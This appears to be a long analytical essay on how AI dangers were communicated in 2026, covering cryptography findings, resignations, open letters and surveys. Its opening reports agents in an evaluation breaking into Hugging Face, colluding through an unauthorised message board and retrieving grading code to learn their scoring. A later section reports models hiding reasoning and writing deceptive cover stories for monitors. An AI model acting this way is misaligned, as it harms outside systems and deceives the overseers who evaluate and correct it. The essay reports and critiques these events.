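The July 2026 incident differed from the other cases because harm had already occurred. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It also said that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to reach OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this account in *AI #195* in November.

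METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, added details in August in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

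The agents cooperated and their isolation had failed, so the incident looks less like a rare malfunction than it would if a single agent had run out of control. Their apparent motive, a better score, makes it less likely that they wanted to escape or do damage. That motive is still worrying, because many AI systems work towards a score of some kind, and these agents seem to have broken into another company's systems for the sake of one.

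California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Mowshowitz and Clark treated what they believed OpenAI did after the attack as evidence about whether accidents will slow the AI race. OpenAI's own phrase, "warning shot", implies that worse incidents may follow.

The number of agents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They were not 1,200 independent cases, because they could read one another's messages and were taking part in the same evaluation. If there are n agents and the correlation between their decisions is ρ, they provide about as much information as

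n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten. The figure of 700 shows how far the behaviour spread on one occasion. It doesn't show that 58% of agents would behave this way in general.

The break-in happened at a real company, so this incident is much less open to the objection critics often make to shutdown and blackmail tests, that researchers wrote a story to provoke the behaviour. It shows that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation can go beyond the limits of their task. But because those agents are presumably looking for weaknesses to exploit, it is weaker evidence that an agent would start breaking into computers while booking travel or writing a sales report.

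METR's involvement was valuable mainly because OpenAI had reasons both to downplay the incident and to exaggerate it. An outside investigation reduced the worry that OpenAI had done either, though METR still depended on the company for access to the evidence.

### Two cryptography announcements in three days

Announcements of cryptography findings in late 2026 began on 30 November, when Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards. Outsiders could check the work. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers and published the same day, records that Anthropic had shared the results with several of them two weeks earlier.

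CIRG explained that the result is important because of how the difficulty of an attack grows as the encryption is scaled up. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old attack takes 2^n steps, where n measures the size of the system, and the new one takes 2^(200 + (log₂ n)²). When n is 100, the old attack takes 2^100 steps and the new one about 2^244, so the new one is useless. When n is 1,000, the old attack takes 2^1000 steps and the new one only about 2^299. Making the system larger therefore protects it much less than people had thought, but the result is harmless for now because nobody can carry out either attack.

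CIRG also reported that Anthropic had found no better attack that would run on an ordinary computer, and that some of its other results strengthened the case for a different kind of lattice cryptography. The group expected people to improve the new attack soon, and said the main uncertainty was whether those improvements would make it easier to break systems in use.

Even so, the announcement caused alarm and then irritation. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that large quantum computers were still years away and that RSA, a method that protects much of the internet, was unaffected. Two days later the NSA issued its own warning, and many people could not tell whether it was about the same thing.

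Anthropic and OpenAI privately reported weaknesses in older cryptography that is still in use, and the NSA later issued a notice about them that named no algorithms. On the day of the notice, the two companies were among eight technology companies that publicly supported the government's call for faster upgrades, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. They did not confirm that the discoveries were theirs until 5 December. By then the Financial Times had already reported that they were, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

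### "Significant threat" and "no immediate threat"

Officials and companies described the danger in ways that sounded contradictory.

| Who spoke | Main audience | How they described the threat | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | Owners and suppliers of national security systems | A "significant threat", together with quantum computing | How much of the threat comes from the AI discoveries |
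| NSA and two other agencies, 2 December | Industry and the public | Not an "immediate and widespread threat" | Whether there is an immediate threat to a few targets |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, 3 December | Journalists | A new and valid discovery, but no immediate threat | Which algorithms it affects |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | The public | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Whether governments or large companies are in more danger |

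These descriptions could all be true. The NSA's notice calls the new discoveries and the existing danger from quantum computers significant in combination. The NSA's joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assesses the AI advances alone.

The "and" in "immediate and widespread" also matters, because a threat could be one without the other. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggested that an attack might already be possible but too expensive for all but a few organisations. In that case, a diplomat whose messages interest a foreign intelligence service should worry now, but someone buying shoes online need not. Valsorda, an engineer who maintains widely used encryption software, was guessing from the wording, and the agencies did not confirm his reading.

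A danger can also be significant today even if nobody can carry out the attack for years. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. If data must stay secret for x years, the upgrade takes y years and a practical attack is z years away, the owner has a problem whenever

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, the upgrade takes 4 years and the attack arrives in 8. Someone who copies an encrypted record today will be able to read it two years too early. A record sent just before the upgrade is finished will be exposed for six years. The hospital would be safe only if the attack were at least 14 years away, so it should start upgrading now, even though the threat isn't immediate in the ordinary sense.

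The agencies could have explained this in two sentences. Because they didn't, readers chose whichever phrase fitted what they already believed. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) observed that people had taken the NSA's text to mean that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended. The summary above *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) said that the US government was playing down the threat and that "its own NSA" disagreed, although the NSA had put its name to both statements. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went much further than the NSA, which had written only that the discoveries affect the security of some systems. By contrast, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked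 modern encryption.

Geller's experts were right about the public evidence. But the agencies had just said that the important evidence was not public, so its absence from the public record showed very little.

### What outsiders could work out

Engineers were searching the NSA's notice for clues within hours of its release. In the accompanying guidance, the agency tells operators to look for several kinds of encryption that it does not approve for national security systems. Valsorda noticed that the list includes 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, but leaves out RSA and larger curves. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

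Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence. The NSA had already recommended RSA and the larger curves in earlier guidance, so he would have expected them on the list with or without a new attack. A clue is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. If the NSA would have written the same list in 90% of the cases where the curves were broken and 60% of the cases where they were not, a reader who thought a break was 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 60%. Hurst trusted Valsorda's judgment and agreed with him on what people should do next, but he thought the public wording was not enough to tell which of them was right.

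Other hints came from people who had, or seemed to have, better information. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several more. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one widely used curve was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Rob Joyce, who used to work at the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices.

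These accounts differ on whether RSA is in danger, how urgent the problem is and what kind of attack exists. An operator with a limited budget had to choose among them by deciding whom to trust.

Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and could lose access to further information if they spoke. This is a serious drawback of private disclosure. Briefing the leading experts helps the government assess a finding, but it also keeps them out of the public discussion when other people most need their help. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, issued one short statement late on 3 December, which did not name any algorithm either.

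The best outside confirmation came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre has the expertise to judge such a claim, but it had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and Whitehouse told journalists to ask the NSA who had made it. The centre's confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies made up the finding, but readers still couldn't tell how dangerous it was.

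Even officials with access to secret information gave different advice. The NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up immediately. Hurst reported that the British centre pointed organisations to the timetable it published in 2025, which gives them until the start of 2031 to finish their most important upgrades. The difference may only reflect their audiences, since the NSA was addressing people who protect military secrets.

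### Whether naming the algorithm would have been better

There is a good case for withholding the method's name, because anyone who learns that the method has a weakness knows where to look and could set thousands of AI agents to find it. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. The companies have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help people develop new attacks.

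Officials can't give precise advice about what to replace without revealing something about what is weak. If Valsorda was right, skilled attackers could have drawn the same conclusion from the guidance, and the secrecy mainly kept less expert defenders from knowing about the weakness. If he was wrong, some of his readers may have replaced the wrong things first. The agencies could have avoided this by publishing broader advice without a revealing list, or by naming the affected methods and withholding only the attack.

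Vagueness also made the precautions riskier. Soghoian feared that panic would produce a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that went into repairing old software that could not handle the year 2000. Hasty changes can bring down important systems even when the warning is correct.

Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the encryption upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Outsiders will be able to check whether they do it, because anyone can see which kind of encryption a website uses. Upgrading on that schedule is expensive, so if the companies meet the date, it will be good evidence that they believed their own warning, though not that the weakness is as serious as they think.

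The companies could also have published a hash of each finding, as Anthropic did with the Mythos flaws. The hashes would not have helped attackers, and would have let people confirm later what the companies knew on that day. They would not have proved when the companies made the discoveries, which the companies have chosen not to disclose. Those dates matter because Soghoian and others want to know how long governments and companies kept the weaknesses to themselves, and whether the NSA already knew about them.

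### What separated the better announcements from the worse

| Danger | What others could do about it | Who outside the company could check it | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Little, apart from improving detectors | Partner researchers, then anyone who used the copy from Brown | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Little, since Anthropic controlled the safeguards | Government testers, and researchers running their own trials | No significant benefit to novices from models of that period |
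| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Repair their software | Software maintainers and government testers | Many of the flaws were real, but smaller models could recognise some of them |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Isolate their own agents better | METR | The agents cooperated, apparently to learn about scoring |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, 2026 | Move to newer encryption | Governments and a few people they briefed | The weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's published attack |

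Whether a remedy existed made the largest difference. Software maintainers who received a report about a flaw could repair it within weeks, whether or not they agreed with Anthropic about the future of AI. In the cryptography case, new standards had been available since 2024, and people could adopt them without knowing what was wrong with the old ones. But members of the public who read that GPT-2 might flood the internet with fake news could do little about it. A company that has found a danger but no remedy has a stronger reason to start with the people who might develop one, as OpenAI did when it shared its larger models with researchers.

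Outside checks had a more limited effect on public reaction. CIRG's prompt assessment of the lattice research did not prevent a wave of alarm, because rumours had been circulating for days. Sabin reported that earlier viral claims about AI and encryption had proved overblown. The assessment did give journalists something to quote, and within two days it was widely known that the published attack was impractical. Nobody could correct the stories about the secret weaknesses as authoritatively.

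Anthropic stated its uncertainty about Opus 4 most clearly, by explaining which question its tests had failed to answer. But "cannot rule out" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Similarly, "no immediate threat" could mean that the threat is six months away or ten years away. In both cases the speakers could have given a rough range without revealing anything useful to an attacker, and the earlier experiments on stated uncertainty suggest that they would have lost little trust.

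In 2019, OpenAI made the best provision for correcting its claims later. It promised in its first announcement to discuss the decision again in six months, published a follow-up that August, and in November reported evidence that made its original fears look exaggerated. The cryptography statements set no date for a follow-up. Anthropic and OpenAI could still set one, for example by promising that once their own critical systems are safe, they will either publish the affected algorithms or explain why they still can't.

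## Open letters, resignations and leaks by AI researchers

When a company announces a danger, its managers choose the wording and the date. Researchers who disagree can sign a letter, resign publicly or talk to a journalist, but they usually have to leave out the test results that would support their case. Four warnings of this kind attracted wide attention between 2023 and 2026.

| Warning | Who gave it | Main claim | Probability given | Evidence offered |
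|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | More than 350 researchers, executives and others | The risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None | None |
| Posts by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | A researcher who had just resigned and one who stayed | People building AI believe it could kill everyone | More than 10% within a decade (Hubinger) | Their knowledge of what colleagues think |
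| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | More than 1,000 people within a week | Anthropic is not a safe AI company | None | The company's policy changes and lobbying |
| Axios report, November 2026 | More than two dozen unnamed sources | Many employees doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest models | None | Descriptions of internal tests |

### One sentence in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's Turing Award, also signed, but their fellow winner Yann LeCun of Meta did not, as IT Brew (2023) reported. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement of the letter,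 noted that Meta's executives had not signed either.

Two months earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had declined to sign a letter asking for a six-month pause. According to Fortune (2023), he thought it lacked technical detail about where to pause. The new statement had even less detail, which probably made it easier to sign. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 50% could fully agree with it, but so could someone who put it at 0.5%, since with eight billion people alive that still amounts to 40 million expected deaths. The signatures therefore showed that many experts took the risk of extinction seriously, but not how high they thought it was.

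The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. This fits the later experiments in which people were more willing to warn once others had done so. The organisers also confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

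But the signatories named no mechanism, date or test result, so nobody could check their statement or learn much from it about what to do. The linguist Emily Bender replied that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and biased systems. Goudarzi (2023), who quoted her in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why companies kept releasing a technology that frightened them. Critics made both points again in 2026.

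### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could improve itself. He added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

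That last sentence is a claim about what people believe, and Coxon was well placed to make it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) points out that Coxon could testify to common thinking at the two companies, but that other things he said were speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, also defended Coxon against false stories about his career and politics.

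Coxon's complaint was narrower than many headlines implied. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they were under, but not fake. He said researchers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. He could still consistently call the company irresponsible if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. However, someone who read only his posts could easily have thought he had watched managers break safety rules.

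Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had named no dangerous project, published no emails and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz asked for specific instances of negligence so that people could correct them. Forlini also thought the lack of detail might help other worried employees speak without feeling they had to prove everything.

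Within an hour and a half of Coxon's post about extinction, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to have one. When Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the posts, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views on X and Coxon's post had 24.1 million.

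Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, wrote that the sentiment was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said the same of many researchers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more cautious. He did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

These replies make it very unlikely that Coxon invented his colleagues' fears. They don't show how common the fears are, because people who agreed had more reason to reply than people who thought the danger negligible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic claimed that more senior employees are generally more concerned. That would be easier to test, because a company could survey its staff anonymously and compare the answers by rank.

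An earlier resignation from Anthropic had met with more mockery. A safety researcher had left, warning that the world was in peril and planning to study poetry, and PC Gamer quoted a joke that such letters were now "a distinct literary genre". Forlini guesses, reasonably, that Coxon's warning spread further because the Hugging Face break-in had given people a concrete example, they were already anxious about jobs and data centres, and Hubinger backed him so quickly.

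### What "more than 10%" means

A personal probability expresses how strongly someone believes something. If Hubinger means his figure literally, he thinks there is a more than one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. The Next Web stressed that this was neither a company forecast nor a measurement. Hubinger did not explain in his post how he had reached it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complained that no one in the media seemed curious to find out. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate, but his endorsement doesn't explain how Hubinger reached his figure.

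The derivation matters because people can reach the same number for very different reasons. Here are two invented examples.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build superintelligence within ten years | 60% | 20% |
| If so, people lose control of it | 40% | 75% |
| If so, everyone dies within the ten years | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of extinction within ten years | 12% | 12% |

A and B could both truthfully say "more than 10%". But if they learned that superintelligence was certain to arrive soon, A's estimate would rise to 20% and B's to 60%. B has a stronger reason to stop companies from building it, while A may hope that research will make it controllable. Someone who hears only the overall estimate can't tell which argument to examine or which remedy to support.

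Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, gave a more useful warning. He put no number on the risk, but he said which condition people would have to change. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he said he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

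**The time span.** Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date and credited Coxon with both. Even Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a critique of such estimates, quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his claim as extinction "by 2030". If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance would be about 1% a year, or about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger might put the chance by 2030 even lower, because he considers the risk from current models low and worries about later ones that could improve themselves.

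Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, included Hubinger's view of current models but changed "more than 10%" to "10%" in the headline. The introduction added the words "without proper safeguards", which were not in Hubinger's post and make the estimate conditional. If someone sees a 10% chance of disaster without safeguards and a 50% chance that companies adopt effective ones, the overall chance is about 5%.

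Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could possibly be similarly bad. One answer is a permanent loss of human control. Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, had already distinguished extinction from a bad future that people survive, and thought there was a good chance of the latter. Reporters often group the two together. Axios listed Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction beside a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly", but these figures can't sensibly be averaged because they describe different outcomes.

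Axios also suggested that insiders and outsiders interpret such numbers differently. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but outsiders think of an aeroplane with a one in ten chance of crashing. The outsiders' interpretation is reasonable, because if someone believes the chance is 10%, the same precautions are justified whether the estimate comes from crash records or from judgment.

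Gold would prefer warnings that explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. He adds that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has broad experience of biology, infrastructure or government. This objection is weak against their claims about AI companies, which they know well, but stronger against a forecast that AI could kill everyone, which depends partly on how well power grids, hospitals and armies would cope.

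In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport tried to supply a mechanism himself. He thinks the dangerous systems are agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. He argues that companies could stop building these with almost no loss of revenue. He may have guessed wrongly about what Hubinger fears, but he gives people a specific proposal to dispute. Hubinger could have done the same by adding two or three sentences on the steps behind his figure and on what would lower it.

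### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatories on the evening of 19 November. Five days later there were more than 1,000, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

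The signatories disagree about the hazard. They include Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; Marcus, who thinks fears of extinction are a fantasy; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Their signatures show that people with opposite views of the technology distrust the same company, but they can't show that extinction is likely. A few signatories also had commercial interests in the matter, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded a competitor, xAI, and now runs another AI company.

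According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center used its announcement to accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as a core advantage. The Center also said that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Outsiders can examine these charges far more easily than a forecast of extinction, because they can compare the company's investor documents with its public warnings, or the old safety policy with the new one. Lobbying is harder to judge. In October someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to its terms and to the decision to circulate it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team,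 replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. To support the signatories' phrase "self-serving regulation", someone would have to show which clauses helped Anthropic more than its rivals or the public.

Readers could also misread "not a safe AI company" as a claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or Google, but the signatories make no such comparison. The introduction to the statement describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, and singles Anthropic out for portraying itself as a safety company. The signatories could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "no safer than its rivals", if they believed that, or by saying that they had not compared the companies.

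The share offering raised more than $81 billion and was the largest in history. The statement did not stop it, but nobody knows what investors would have paid otherwise. Most large buyers in such offerings decide before trading begins, so a statement published the day before trading began had little time to influence them. Publishing a month earlier would have been a better way to inform investors, though the day the organisers chose was good for press attention.

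### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They said the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

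A journalist who knows the sources can partly serve as a trusted intermediary. With more than two dozen sources, it is very unlikely that one resentful employee made the story up. But we can't tell from this number how many people "many employees" refers to. If 24 of a company's 4,000 staff tell a journalist that they share a fear, the true share could be anywhere from 0.6% to nearly everyone. Some of the sources worked outside the companies, and several may have been describing the same few tests.

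Readers could check that Anthropic had a stronger model than the public did, because one of its mathematicians had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. There was less public evidence that such models are hard to control, although the Hugging Face break-in had also involved unreleased models.

Axios weakened the report with a headline that called the models "too powerful to ever release". The article doesn't support "ever", because some of the insiders it describes believed the problem was fixable. "Difficult, if not impossible" to control is also too vague, because it could describe a model that escapes its restrictions in one test out of a thousand or one that escapes every time. The sources could probably have given a rough frequency without revealing who they were.

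OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Axios printed, neither company denied the main claim. This is only weak confirmation, since companies often avoid discussing unreleased products. Anthropic's point about internal use was a good one, because if a model can break out during a test, not selling it removes only some of the danger.

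### The charge of criti-hype

Many critics saw the warnings of 2026 as criti-hype, or criticism that feeds hype. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders talk of wiping out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also says that stories of rogue agents impress investors. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains partly about journalists, who repeat round numbers without asking for evidence until people no longer know what to believe.

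Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues more carefully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be an advertisement even when the danger is real and the person describing it is honest. Buyers will assume that a technology capable of ending civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email. He points out that experts gave similar warnings in 2023, before investors put hundreds of billions of dollars more into AI. But the order of events doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money, since investors may have ignored them and paid for products that sold well.

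Ball also thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He worries that talk of extinction distracts from fraud, deepfakes and copyright infringement, and cites the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe's view that such talk may create a smokescreen, whether or not anyone intends it. He also objects to calling AI agents "rogue", because the word takes attention away from the company that ran them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a plainer account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left its agents a route to the internet.

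Mitchell's account explains how the agents got out and suggests that ordinary security would have stopped them, but it doesn't explain why so many went on to attack another company. A careful warning about the incident would cover both the engineers' mistakes and the agents' behaviour, because the two need different remedies.

Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction in individual readers, but their experiments did not cover what journalists and politicians spend their time on. Researchers could test for distraction in those groups by counting news reports and parliamentary hearings about fraud or deepfakes in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026, and comparing the counts with those from the same weeks a year earlier.

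### Telling a sincere warning from a promotion

Some of the people who gave warnings made financial sacrifices. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. This is good but imperfect evidence of sincerity, because he still owned part of OpenAI, which was also considering a share offering. Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. That is weaker evidence because the trade was hypothetical.

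People with no shares in AI companies have also become worried. Just after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would leave mathematical research to work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) reports that Tsimerman feared extinction but also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so he may have given up less than it seems. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried to be. He calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

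Gowers used to dismiss the danger with arguments that he later found had well-known answers. His change of mind shows that the case for concern can persuade a capable person who does not profit from it. But he says he has no original arguments, so his agreement adds no new evidence about AI. Newport, by contrast, doubts that today's kind of agent can become superintelligent, but thinks the companies' own statements are reason enough for governments to act.

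You can't tell whether a claim is true from the motive of the person making it. A locksmith who says your lock is weak may want to sell you another, but you can test the lock. Motives matter more when the evidence is secret or the claim is about the distant future, because then you have little to rely on except the speaker's word. The table lists observations that would help distinguish sincere warnings from promotion.

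| What to compare | Expected from a sincere warner | Expected from a promoter | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public statements | At least as worried in private | More worried in public | Coxon says senior staff sound more afraid in private |
| Personal finances | Accepts a loss | Keeps everything | Coxon gave up Anthropic equity but kept OpenAI equity |
| Content of the warning | Includes failures that could put off customers | Dwells on the product's power | Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence |
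| Messages to investors | Describe the same danger | Present the danger as an advantage | The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of this |
| Laws supported | Would cost the warner's own company | Would mainly burden its rivals | People dispute what Anthropic's draft bill would do |

Private messages would probably be the best evidence, because people have little reason to advertise a product to colleagues who already know it. Coxon's account of them is only one person's word, but lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI may make some internal emails public. Emails that showed executives laughing at the dangers they described in public would make the critics' case much stronger. If executives turned out to be more frightened than they had admitted, that would be a reason to worry less about hype and more about what companies leave out.

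Serazio thinks that even a sincere warning sells the product, so none of these observations would refute him. To test his claim, an economist could look at the share prices of AI companies in the hours after unexpected warnings such as Coxon's. A rise would support him, while a fall would suggest that investors were thinking more about regulation and lawsuits than about the product's power. The test would need more than one warning, because share prices move for many other reasons.

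### Whether the signatories speak for the field

An open letter signed by many famous researchers may still represent only a small part of the profession. The largest survey of AI researchers suggests that few of them worry most about extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), Stilgoe and other researchers at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%), jobs (7%) or hype (5%).

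The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the replies it analysed came from about 4.3% of the people it emailed. If researchers who worry most about extinction were half as likely to reply as others, their true share would be about 6% instead of 3%. To make up half the profession, they would have to be about 32 times less likely to reply, which is hard to believe. The low response rate therefore makes the 3% figure uncertain, but not so uncertain that these researchers could be a majority.

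The wording of the question is a greater obstacle to comparing this result with Hubinger's estimate. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance that AI will spread misinformation might name misinformation as their main worry. That researcher would count among the 97% in this survey, but would also match the median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey because it treated researchers as forecasters and came from an organisation concerned with existential risk. Their own question shows which worry comes first, but not how large the others are.

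The researchers in their survey replied in June and July 2024, more than two years before Coxon resigned, although the results appeared in March 2026. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations, whereas Coxon was describing the people who build frontier models, many of whom see systems that university researchers can't use. The people building these models may know more about the danger, or they may have absorbed the beliefs of those around them. O'Donovan and colleagues cite evidence from other technologies that those closest to the work tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. Hubinger's willingness to put a number on the risk of extinction doesn't obviously fit that pattern, though someone can give a number and still be uncertain.

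In the newer survey that Sandle reported, a majority favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is consistent with the 3%, since someone may want to slow down because of jobs, cyberattacks or the concentration of power. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between them can't show that researchers became more afraid of extinction after 2024. To show that, someone would have to ask a similar sample the 2024 question again.

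Most researchers also see large benefits. In the 2024 survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another study, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Someone with both views could consistently sign a letter about extinction and apply for a job at Anthropic.

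### Whether the public moved

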